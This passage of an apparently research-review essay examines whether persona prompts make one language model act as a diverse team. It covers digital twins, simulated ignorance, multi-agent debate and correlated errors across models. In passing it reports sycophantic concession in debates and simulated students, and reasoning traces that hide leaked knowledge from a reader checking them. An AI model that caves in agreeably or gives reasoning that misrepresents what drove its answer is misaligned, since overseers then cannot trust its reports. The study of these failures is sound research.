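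The study therefore offers little evidence that the characters made human writing more varied than usual. It offers somewhat better evidence that they avoided the loss of variety Doshi and Hauser found, since the margins of error make an equally large rise in similarity unlikely. But no group received ideas from the original uniform prompt, so the newer model or the different participants could also explain why the two experiments had different results.

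### Do simulated people disagree as much as real ones?

Researchers can check a character's opinions against those of the people it is supposed to represent. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) proposed using language models to simulate samples of survey respondents. In 2024, Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,000 people to simulate each of them. Researchers now call a character based on a particular person's data a digital twin.

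A set of twins can match a group's average and still fail to reproduce its disagreements. Suppose five people answer a question with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five twins answer 3, their average is right but the disagreement is gone. If the twins answer 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average and spread are right, but the twins of the people who answered 1 and 5 have swapped opinions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore uses three scores: how close each twin's answer is to the person's, whether the twins rank people in the right order, and the ratio of the twins' spread to the people's. A twin that always gives a moderate answer can do well on the first score alone.

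Prompted characters generally match the average of people's answers more easily than the spread. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people averaged 3.579 on a questionnaire scale and their digital twins averaged 3.573. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.451 for the people and 0.355 for the twins, about a fifth smaller. The study suggests that the twins' answers may be drawn towards the model's own overall average.

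Prompted characters match individual people poorly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues used twins based on detailed personal data in 19 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a person's answers and the twin's, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. More detailed data made the differences among twins more realistic but did not recover each person's exact answers. In a comparison with 67,201 respondents in 74 countries, models reproduced most of the differences associated with demographic traits but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

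Vague descriptions don't fully explain the lack of variety. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a test in which models filled in personality questionnaires as particular people, given each person's true scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Many of the models still gave answers close to a typical person's or to their own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

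The reduced spread hurts internal pluralism more than the low correlation does. If the characters' opinions cluster around the model's default, a laboratory that polls 100 of them on whether to stop a training run may see much less disagreement than it would among 100 engineers. The low correlation does little direct harm, because a laboratory doesn't need its sceptical physicist to match any real physicist. It does suggest that the details in a description influence a character's opinions less than they would a real person's.

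Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that characters can also differ more in how they sound than in what they think. They describe a simulated town meeting about compulsory flood insurance, attended by rural residents, city planners, coastal residents and low-income tenants. All of them end up supporting the same subsidy and talk about equity and resilience in general terms. Nobody mentions displaced tenants, lost income from land or the burden on local taxes. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the narrow spread in the twin studies.

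Stereotypes are another source of misleading variety. Li and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which GPT-4 used greetings such as "Hey girl!" when it answered as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when it answered as a white man. Such greetings would increase the difference between the two groups as measured by embeddings, while making everyone within a group sound alike. Prompting a model with 50 demographic labels could produce 50 recognisable voices and still omit most of the disagreement among real people, much of which is between people who share a label.

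Any simulation must simplify, and a laboratory might accept a stereotyped statistician who draws its attention to the sample size. But a second, third and fourth statistician would add little. Kang and colleagues' account suggests that a base model would invent a different statistician each time. The twin studies suggest that assistants vary their characters less than they should, so the laboratory would have to specify the differences itself.

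### Who supplies the variety?

In all these experiments, something other than the default Assistant helped choose the characters. Deng and colleagues drew their ordinary characters at random from a collection. Wan and Kalman had OpenAI's o1-preview suggest ways creative people differ, expanded these into 14 groups of traits, and combined traits at random. Moon and colleagues used a program that rejected characters too similar to existing ones. A sceptic could say that the variety came from the collection, the random draws or the program, just as a laboratory director can get varied work from identical researchers by assigning them rival approaches from a list.

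The objection is partly right, but the outside contribution can be very small. The answers to about 18 yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of 200,000 characters. A short phrase about an ink chemist doesn't list ten fitness products, so the model still has to supply nearly everything in the answer. Without help, though, it fails to vary its choices among the things it could write.

Asking the model to choose the characters itself may not produce enough variety, because it tends to repeat itself. Moon and colleagues tested a method in which a language model writes characters to suit the task. By the Vendi score, five such characters were equivalent to only 1.8 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 for five random characters and 3.2 for five evolved ones. A laboratory can correct this by drawing characters at random from a long list, which takes almost no effort.

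The cue may not have to be a character. Wan and Kalman cite a 2025 study in which Bordas and colleagues also increased the diversity of a model's ideas, most effectively by introducing new, unrelated knowledge. Deng and colleagues could test this by replacing "an award-winning ink chemist" with a paragraph about ink. If the paragraph worked as well, the model could still offer a laboratory many starting points, but there would be little reason to call them perspectives.

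## Do the characters know different things?

The shared-knowledge objection is that a model's characters all run on the same weights, so they have the same gaps and may have the same false beliefs. A human ink chemist who joined a laboratory would bring knowledge that nobody else there had, but a model told to play an ink chemist can draw only on what it has already learned about ink.

Marks and colleagues give three possible reasons why their story character might say that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong. The author may believe it too, or be unable to write the character any better. Or the author may have chosen the number for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues use the example to explain odd mistakes by AI assistants, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry".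 They think such mistakes usually come from the model's limits, which correspond to the author's limits in the second case.

An author can control only the mistakes they intend the characters to make. They can ask for a student who gets subtraction wrong and a teacher who gets it right. But if the model miscounts the letters in a word, a proofreader, a typesetter and a professor of linguistics may all miscount them, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look well checked. A change of character can fix a mistake if the model already has what it needs to avoid it. For example, the proofreader might spell the word one letter at a time and get the right count, because the role prompted a better method.

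### What a team pools

People bring observations, methods and values to a team as well as facts. Suppose four engineers meet to find out why a training run keeps crashing. One remembers reading that a certain chip makes errors when it overheats. Another sat beside the machines last week and noticed that a fan stopped before each crash. A third always looks for the smallest program that still fails. The fourth cares more about protecting the data than about finishing on time, and wants to stop the run now.

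A character cannot give the model new facts or observations, although it might change which facts appear in the answer. A model told that it spent last week beside the machines will have to invent what it saw there. Copies of a model can gather separate experience if the laboratory gives them different jobs, but they would benefit just as much without personas.

Characters seem more likely to differ in their methods and habits of attention than in their knowledge, because a prompt can change which facts the model considers first. Their values can differ too, though perhaps by less than their labels suggest. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) compared characters' moral judgments and found that groups differed in how much blame they assigned rather than in its direction. Authoritarian-right characters blamed people most and libertarian-left characters least. Conservative characters put more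 weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. A laboratory could use such characters to anticipate objections to a plan, but they may agree on the verdict more often than real people with those politics would.

### Can a model play someone who knows less?

Ignorance is sometimes useful. A doctor in 1960 who had never heard of Palmer's study would have had one less reason to give up on bacteria. More commonly, a laboratory may want a reviewer to check a calculation without knowing what answer the others expect. If information in a model still affects characters who are meant to lack it, they will tend to make the same choices as the well-informed characters.

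Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with questions from forecasting tournaments. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions were about events that happened before any of the models' training data ended, so the outcomes were probably in that data. Others were about events that happened after all the training data ended. If the models could ignore the outcomes in their training data, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

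The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where press coverage was presumably heaviest.

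To check whether harder questions explained the later results, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. This is only one pair of models, but question difficulty can't explain the difference between their scores on the 2024 questions.

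Nearly 99% of the reasoning models' traces made no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067. A laboratory that read its reviewer's reasoning to confirm that the reviewer did not know about later events would often be wrongly reassured.

Newer models show a similar mismatch between what a character says it knows and how it behaves. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had characters rate obscure products, chemicals and organisations on a seven-point scale. They gave each real item an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. When the prompt said a character had never heard of a real item, the character never claimed to know it in 96 questions put to each of two models. But across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families,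 such characters rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points above their twins.

This doesn't prove that the characters were using hidden facts. "Husk" is an English word and "humb" isn't, so a person who had never heard of either product might also prefer the real one, and Lee and colleagues did not test any people. Household chemicals provide better evidence. Characters rated chemicals with favourable facts on record 0.29 points above their twins, and chemicals with unfavourable facts 0.57 points below. A general liking for real words would not push the ratings in opposite directions. But even brands with bad records were rated above their twins, so familiarity probably explains some of the overall result.

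### Secrets in the prompt

A character may also need to be ignorant of something in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes to test this. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang counted how often the reply mentioned the hidden fact and subtracted how often it mentioned the fact from the twin scene.

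In 11 models with public weights, characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. When asked separately, most of these models could correctly state what the character could perceive. Telling a model to write the line as the scene's author instead of as the character reduced this leak of information by only about six points. We would expect this if the characters' words always came from an author who had read the whole scene.

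The strongest commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 hardly ever leaked, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed within about five points of the guessing rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage of the overheard speech fell from 26 points on its lowest reasoning setting to 3 on a high one. So models can learn to limit a character to what it knows, but this ability can be fragile. In one set of scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from no leaks to 21 points when Zhang changed the layout, wording and character description.

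For the commercial models, Zhang measured only whether a character mentioned the secret. A character may not mention the mirror and still be more inclined to look in the warehouse. When four of the public models had to choose where to search, the hidden fact changed their choices by 49 to 63 points. Nobody has shown that the commercial models' choices are unaffected by hidden facts, and the product ratings give some reason to doubt it.

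Zhang's most reliable remedy was to remove the secret from the prompt and describe only what the character could observe, which reduced the average leak in the public models from about 61 points to zero. A laboratory can likewise leave the expected answer out of its reviewer's prompt, but it cannot leave out Palmer's study, which is already in the model's weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make a model itself ignorant, by training it from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. To use this method, the laboratory would need a second model rather than another character played by the first.

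### Students who understand too quickly

Teachers and developers of tutoring software also need characters who know less, because they want simulated students to practise on. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as keeping a character within an "epistemic boundary", which specifies the concepts and strategies the learner can currently use and the gaps and misconceptions that cause their errors.

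Suppose a student calculates 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A hint about borrowing from the tens column should help this student much more than a hint about some other kind of mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a student's wrong answer, followed by a hint about the real misconception, a hint about a different one, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong. The simulated students mostly just solved the problem again. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B changed to the correct answer 91%, 89% and 73% of the time after these three kinds of feedback, in that order, and Qwen3-4B did so 94%, 93% and 92% of the time.

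The test was somewhat unfair to the models because Do and colleagues never specified which misconception to simulate. A model given only "63" has to infer the faulty method. Real students also sometimes correct themselves after hearing that they are wrong, and the experiment included no real students for comparison. The results improved considerably after further training on examples of students who changed their minds only after a relevant hint, so results from prompting alone may be a poor guide to what a model can learn.

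Models imitate a beginner's mistakes better when the prompt describes them. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) tested whether 13 models could predict what a beginner with a specified misconception would think a short program does. The frontier models did this reliably, but models specially trained on code tended to predict what the program would actually do. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 did not produce a realistic range of bugs until its prompt listed the common errors and how often students made them.

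Kang and colleagues find that base models reproduce many typical human errors and wrong methods even without such a list, though usually at lower rates than people do. The researchers are working on a second model that would judge how likely a person with a given background is to know each fact, and accept or reject the base model's answer accordingly.

A laboratory can probably get a character with a particular false belief if it can describe the belief. It would be harder to reproduce the many gaps in a real person's knowledge that nobody has listed. This makes ignorant characters less useful in a search, because the laboratory may not know which of its own beliefs is hindering the search. In 1960, it would have had to ask for a doctor who was unaware of Palmer's study, and it would have had no reason to do so unless it already suspected the study.

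### Can a role bring up knowledge that the default answer leaves out?

A model's weights hold far more knowledge than any one answer uses. Janus's anecdote about the super-smart AI suggests that giving the model a role can draw out some of the rest, but a single anecdote could just reflect a lucky sample. A proper test would use questions that the default assistant gets wrong no matter how many times it is sampled, and compare the answers given with a relevant role, an irrelevant role, and a longer prompt with no role.

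The fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closest to this, though it concerns ideas rather than facts. Raising GPT-4o's temperature did not close the gap in variety between its ideas and people's, but using ordinary characters did on the category measure. The characters therefore brought up kinds of product that the model presumably knew about but seldom suggested without them, even at a higher temperature.

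Suppose the model has read a forum post about a chip that makes errors when it overheats. When asked why a training run keeps crashing, the assistant suggests that the learning rate is too high, as most textbooks would. A character who repairs computers may mention the chip. But the laboratory could also have asked the assistant to consider hardware faults, and either way it would need a reason to think of hardware. Assigning a role is better than asking directly only when the laboratory can pick the role without knowing what it will bring up, for example by drawing it at random from a long list.

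A fact that comes up in this way still needs checking. A role can elicit a half-remembered forum post, but it can also elicit an invented one, and a confident repairman would present both in the same tone. (Whether panels of characters get more answers right is a matter for experiments on their performance.)

### Where the characters separate inside a network

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. The last layer's output determines the next word. Researchers can record the numbers at each layer and find where those for two characters begin to differ.

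Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, did this with three small models of 32 layers each. They compared statements typical of 14 kinds of person, including utilitarians, extraverts and political conservatives, with statements that each kind of person would reject. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3, the ethical outlooks overlapped most, sharing 17.6% of that layer's numbers. Political views had the most numbers unique to them, though never more than 5.5%.

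This is weak evidence that a model has shared knowledge with separate characters on top. The models were reading statements, not playing the people who might have made them. "I am quiet and don't socialize much" also differs in meaning from "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks", and the late layers may have been registering only that difference.

Experiments with actual persona prompts tend to find the separation earlier. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and found that consistent differences formed about halfway through the layers. *PersonaManifold* (2026) looks for persona information in layers 12 to 20, which would be the middle of a 32-layer model. Poonia and Jain, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied a task with objectively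 correct answers and found that early layers already turn the words of a persona prompt into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses to shape the answer.

Kozlowski and colleagues measured how the models related about 9,500 common words to scales such as good–bad and liberal–conservative. With no persona, a word's position on one of these two scales was almost unrelated to its position on the other (a correlation of 0.02). For the liberal character, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. For the conservative character, the correlation was about as strong but reversed. Subtler associations changed too. "Hard" was associated with "good" for the conservative character but nearly unrelated to it for the liberal one.

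To test whether these differences resembled real political ones, the researchers trained small language models from scratch on partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails, one set on liberal texts and one on conservative texts. Across eight large models, the differences between the two characters correlated with the differences between the separately trained models at 0.64 on average. So a one-sentence prompt gave each character some of the associations that a model might learn from training only on that side's texts.

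The associations also affected the models' answers. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity along one scale, its ratings on other scales changed, and the differences between the two characters' associations predicted how these changes would differ between the characters (a correlation of 0.69). This is some of the best evidence that characters vary in more than voice. However, it concerns politics, and the training data contain an enormous amount of text from each political side. Two schools of materials science have written much less, and nobody knows whether a prompt would separate them equally well.

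### Does the network keep its own record of the truth?

If a model represents what is true separately from what a character says, then every character has access to the same underlying beliefs, including the false ones. Kozlowski and colleagues tested for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. They trained three kinds of probe on thousands of uncontroversial statements, such as the true statement that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film and the false one that it is a romantic comedy. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. They stayed nearly as accurate with the political characters, except that one probe fell from 97% to 88% for the conservative.

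The researchers then applied the same probes to 360 statements on disputed topics such as climate change and election fraud. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of truth on one probe was 86% with no persona and 98% for the liberal character. For the conservative character, the median was well below 50% on all three probes. The model seems to represent the same claim as true for one character and false for the other.

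One interpretation is that characters share the ordinary facts and differ only where people differ. That would suit a laboratory, where rival interpretations of common knowledge are useful. But liberals and conservatives agree about what kind of film *2001* is, so a probe that tracked only what the current speaker would assert would give the same results. The experiment therefore cannot establish that the model has a separate record of the truth. A better test would use a character who sincerely believes the film is a romantic comedy. Kozlowski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and others in which a model's internal signs of factual truth could flip as it took on a role during a conversation, so ordinary facts may be less stable than they look here.

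Whichever interpretation is right, the characters cannot correct the model's errors. If the model has the wrong melting point for a metal, and no group of writers disputes that value, no persona prompt gives it a reason to represent the correct one. Some characters may not even express views that the model has learned. The conservative character, for example, rarely denied the reality of climate change, although the training data surely include writing by many people who do.

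### Colleagues who read the same textbooks

A defender of internal pluralism can reply that human colleagues share most of their knowledge too. Two statisticians may have learned from the same textbook and still notice different faults in an experiment. Everyone in the Dutch casinos looked at the same container, and their personal biases still differed. A model's characters also share far more knowledge than any textbook contains, so they may find it easier than a team of metallurgists would to solve a problem that needs a fact from law and a fact from metallurgy.

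This reply is weaker when much of the characters' error comes from mistakes they share. Suppose gaps and errors in the model's knowledge account for half the variance in each character's guesses. Even if persona prompts made the other half completely independent, the error correlation would be 0.5. By the formula for effective team size, any number of characters would then be worth at most two independent members.

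The reply also leaves out the engineer who noticed the fan. Colleagues read the same textbooks, but they have worked in different places for years, and much of what they saw there was never written down where a model could train on it, such as a failed experiment that went unpublished or an instrument that gives bad readings on humid days. A character can be told that it has had such a career, but it has made none of the observations. A laboratory can have copies of its model run different experiments and keep separate notes, and after a few months each copy's notes will contain something that no other copy's do. Those copies would know different things even if they all still answered as the same Assistant.

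## Do several characters solve problems better than one?

Characters played by one model share its knowledge, but they may still do better as a group if they use that knowledge differently. Experiments can test this, provided they compare the group with the right alternative. Asking ten characters costs about ten times as much as asking the assistant once, and most ways of spending ten times the computing power will beat a single quick answer. A laboratory that can afford ten answers to a question could spend the money in four ways:

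- **Longer thought:** the assistant gives one answer but reasons about it for ten times as long.
- **Repeated samples:** the assistant answers ten times, and the commonest answer wins.
- **A character panel:** one model answers as ten different characters, and the laboratory combines their answers.
- **A model panel:** the ten answers come from several different models.

The case for internal pluralism holds only if a panel of characters played by one model solves problems better than repeated samples from that model. A panel of different models is a useful benchmark, because its lead over the character panel gives a rough idea of what a single model lacks.

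A vote among repeated samples from one assistant is hard to beat. Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time on 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, it is right only 20% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If it answers each question once, it gets 60 right on average. A vote among a very large number of samples gets 80 right, because the most common answer is correct for all of the first group and wrong for all of the second. Voting removes the noise but leaves the bias, as averaging did for the casino visitors who guessed repeatedly. To beat the vote, a panel of characters has to get some of the last 20 questions right without getting as many of the first 80 wrong.

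### Does playing an expert help?

The simplest experiments use one character at a time. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave 162 roles to models with public weights from four families and tested them on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. No role did significantly better than asking the question without a role, and some did worse. Experts in the question's subject, such as a lawyer answering a law question, were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than experts in other subjects.

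Giving a model a role changes its answers but does not reliably improve them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and compared the results with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases on all five sets of questions.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports somewhat more favourable results. Expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details in a persona's description, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants both variety and accuracy, because the ordinary characters who made GPT-4o's fitness products more varied consisted almost entirely of such details.

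Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy would rise considerably if somebody could pick the best role for each question. But most of the methods they tried for choosing the role in advance, including trained classifiers, did little better than a random choice. The result is also weaker evidence for using roles than it looks, because with four options and 162 roles, even pure guessing would nearly always produce the right option at least once. A fair control would let the assistant answer each question 162 times and count it as solved if any answer was right.

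### What happens in a debate?

Much of the research on groups uses multi-agent debate. An agent here is a running copy of a model with its own prompt, which may or may not give it a character. A typical debate has four steps.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent sees the question again together with the other agents' answers, and writes a revised answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.
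4. A majority vote or a separate judge settles the final answer.

Five agents that each revise their answer twice write 15 answers. The later prompts are also long, because they contain what the other agents wrote.

The first results were encouraging. In 2023 Du and colleagues introduced the basic method and reported better factual accuracy and reasoning. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) presented Solo Performance Prompting, in which one model takes on several personas that collaborate. This reduced invented facts and outperformed both step-by-step reasoning and having the model revise its own draft. But both of those methods work on a single answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the personas would have beaten repeated samples. The paper also says it is unclear how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a particular field.

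In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (first titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Debate usually beat an assistant that answered immediately, as early reports had found. It did much worse against an assistant told to think step by step, even though that assistant gave only one answer and the debates typically used about six. Each debate method did significantly better than step-by-step reasoning in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

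The table averages their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini over the seven benchmarks on which a majority vote is possible.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One immediate answer | 74.0% |
| One step-by-step answer | 79.0% |
| Repeated step-by-step answers with a vote | 80.4% |
| Debate without roles | 77.7% |
| Debate with roles (ChatEval) | 78.2% |
| An "angel" and a "devil" before a judge | 71.3% |
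| Debate without roles, mixing in Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% |

Repeated sampling did better than every kind of debate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatEval and to the debates without roles, because their agents were not told to think step by step, and Zhang and colleagues found that this instruction improves them. The angel and the devil had that instruction and still came last. Their method corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, as one might expect when one character's job is to object.

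Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about mixing models. Over nine benchmarks, the mixed debate scored 6.4% higher than the average of two single-model debates, one with each model. This comparison favors mixing, since a laboratory would use the better model. Over the seven benchmarks in the table, the mixed debate did no better than repeated samples from GPT-4o-mini alone.

### Why does discussion add so little?

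*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. It tested groups of five identical agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, a vote among five independent answers was right 76.9% of the time, and the best form of debate was right 73.8% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The best debates used fifteen answers per question, compared with five for the votes.

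The worst debates had a central agent that read the others' answers and wrote the revised answer for the group. With Qwen, this arrangement solved 73% of school mathematics problems, while a simple vote solved 94%. This is a problem for premise 4 of internal pluralism, because an assistant that combines the team's contributions can replace a correct majority answer with a mistake of its own.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of belief. Suppose each agent keeps a tally of evidence for the possible answers. An agent with six points out of ten for the right answer gives that answer 60% of the time. It then sees the answers of five agents with the same beliefs and adds a point for each. On average, three of the five are right, so the tally becomes nine out of 15, which is still 60%. In general, if an agent has a tally of S points, a share p of them for the right answer, and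 sees n answers from agents with the same p, its expected new share is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Some debates will move towards the truth and others away from it, but their average accuracy won't change. The real agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

This model assumes that agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasons. If good arguments persuaded agents more than bad ones, debate would improve their beliefs. The flat accuracy suggests that this rarely happened with these language models. Zhang and colleagues print an example of how debate can fail. Three agents had to say what a person having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, each citing the other side's choice as a reason. The majority answer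 became "laughter", although no agent had found an error.

In the tally model, agents also become more alike, because they all add the same answers to their tallies. Agreement therefore grows without improving accuracy, so a laboratory that treats unanimity as a sign of truth will become more confident for no good reason. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which debates often converged on the majority opinion even when it was a common misconception.

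Characters may also give in for two other reasons, though both are conjectures. First, post-training encourages models to be agreeable, so a model playing a sceptical physicist will probably concede too soon. Second, the description of the physicist may be one sentence long, while the transcript of the debate soon runs to several pages. If a model infers who is writing from everything in its prompt, as the mixture formula suggests, those pages of polite discussion may outweigh the sentence. We would then expect the characters to agree unanimously, as they did in the town meeting on flood insurance.

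The remedy is to have members commit to an answer before they see what the others think. Zollman's scientists similarly did better when they saw only some of one another's results. A vote among independent answers does this completely. Choi and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which an agent whose answer matched the majority kept it in the next round. This raised the average accuracy of two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the simple vote.

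### Character panels against repeated samples

The agents described so far were mostly copies of the same assistant. Choi and colleagues also compared five identical agents with panels of characters. For school mathematics, the panel was an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. For questions from medical examinations, it included a doctor and a psychologist.

| Agents | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, vote | Medicine, one answer | Medicine, vote |
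|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 87.1% | 94.0% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Characters | 80.5% | 93.7% | 78.9% | 82.4% |

In mathematics, the average character scored almost seven points lower than the assistant, yet the characters' vote was about as accurate as the assistant's. The characters made more mistakes, but those mistakes must have been easier to outvote. The laboratory therefore gained almost nothing by using characters, as when the optimist's and pessimist's guesses averaged out to the assistant's own.

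The medical result supports internal pluralism better. The characters were individually as good as the assistant, and their vote scored three points higher. Debate raised their accuracy further, to 84.2%. But judging by the scores, the test had 272 questions, so three points is only eight questions. The roles also came from an earlier study that had searched for the best team on similar subjects, and a laboratory with a new problem could not do that search.

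Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full comparison in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of two to 16 agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic, science, medicine and common sense, using three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). The table shows the highest average accuracy each kind of team reached at any size.

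| Team | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, default prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different characters | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Three models, default prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Three models, different characters | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Compared with voting over repeated samples from one model, giving the model's agents different characters raised the vote's score by half a point, less than a tenth of the six-point gain from using three models.

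The six points probably overstate what different models contribute. Each single-model score is an average over the three models, so a mixed team could beat it partly because the team's stronger members outvote its weakest. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, a vote among Qwen agents was 4.5 points more accurate than one among Llama agents, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Picking each team's best size after seeing the results also favours whichever kind of team had scores that varied most. These biases give no reason to think that characters add more than half a point. That comparison is the fairest in the table, because the same three models supplied both scores.

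The last row is the most puzzling, because characters added only half a point to the vote within one model but more than five points to a mixed team. A second comparison in the same study also found that characters helped mixed teams. With 16 agents, the gain averaged 4.6 points across the seven benchmarks (the study's summary gives 7.5, but that doesn't match its separate results). Neither new perspectives nor noise easily explains this pattern, since new perspectives should have helped a single model too and noise alone should not have helped the mixed teams. Perhaps some roles suit only some models, so that a logician helps in one and not in another. A laboratory with several models may therefore want to try characters even if they do little for each model alone.

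Yang and colleagues explain their results by counting "effective channels", or independent lines of evidence. In their model, each channel uncovers a share α of whatever the team still doesn't know, so after K channels at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. If α is 0.3, one channel leaves 70% and five leave about 17%. A copy of the language model that repeats another copy's reasoning uses more computing power without increasing K.

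They estimated K without knowing the right answers by measuring how much the embeddings of the agents' reasoning differed, much as the Vendi score does. On a set of science questions, using different characters raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35, while using different models raised it only to 1.25. But the characters improved the accuracy of the vote by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the models. The characters evidently wrote different text but made much the same mistakes. The diversity scores in studies of product ideas and story plots may therefore be weak evidence of whether the same characters would correct one another.

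These experiments used models that are small or old by 2026 standards, and none of the experiments properly tested longer reasoning. Telling GPT-4o-mini to think step by step lengthens its reasoning only modestly, but even that helped more than any of the single-model debates. Later reasoning models think for far longer before they answer, and some of what they write reads like a debate.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

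A panel of models is a good benchmark for internal pluralism only if its members err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' recorded answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

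Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less varied than one that includes some weaker models.

The 60% figure can't be used in the formula for effective team size, which depends on how the members' errors vary together over all questions. The figure covers only the questions that both models missed, and it doesn't measure how often that happened. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. A multiple-choice question can have one especially tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

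In a third experiment, twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If the errors average zero and vary equally for every model, 20 such models are worth roughly 1.5 independent members, slightly less than ten guesses from one casino visitor. An unlimited number of models would be worth little more than 20.

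That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so any oddity in that rating appears in all the errors and makes the models look more alike than they are. But even if the true correlation were 0.4, the limit would be only 2.5 independent members.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, however different they are. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

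similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

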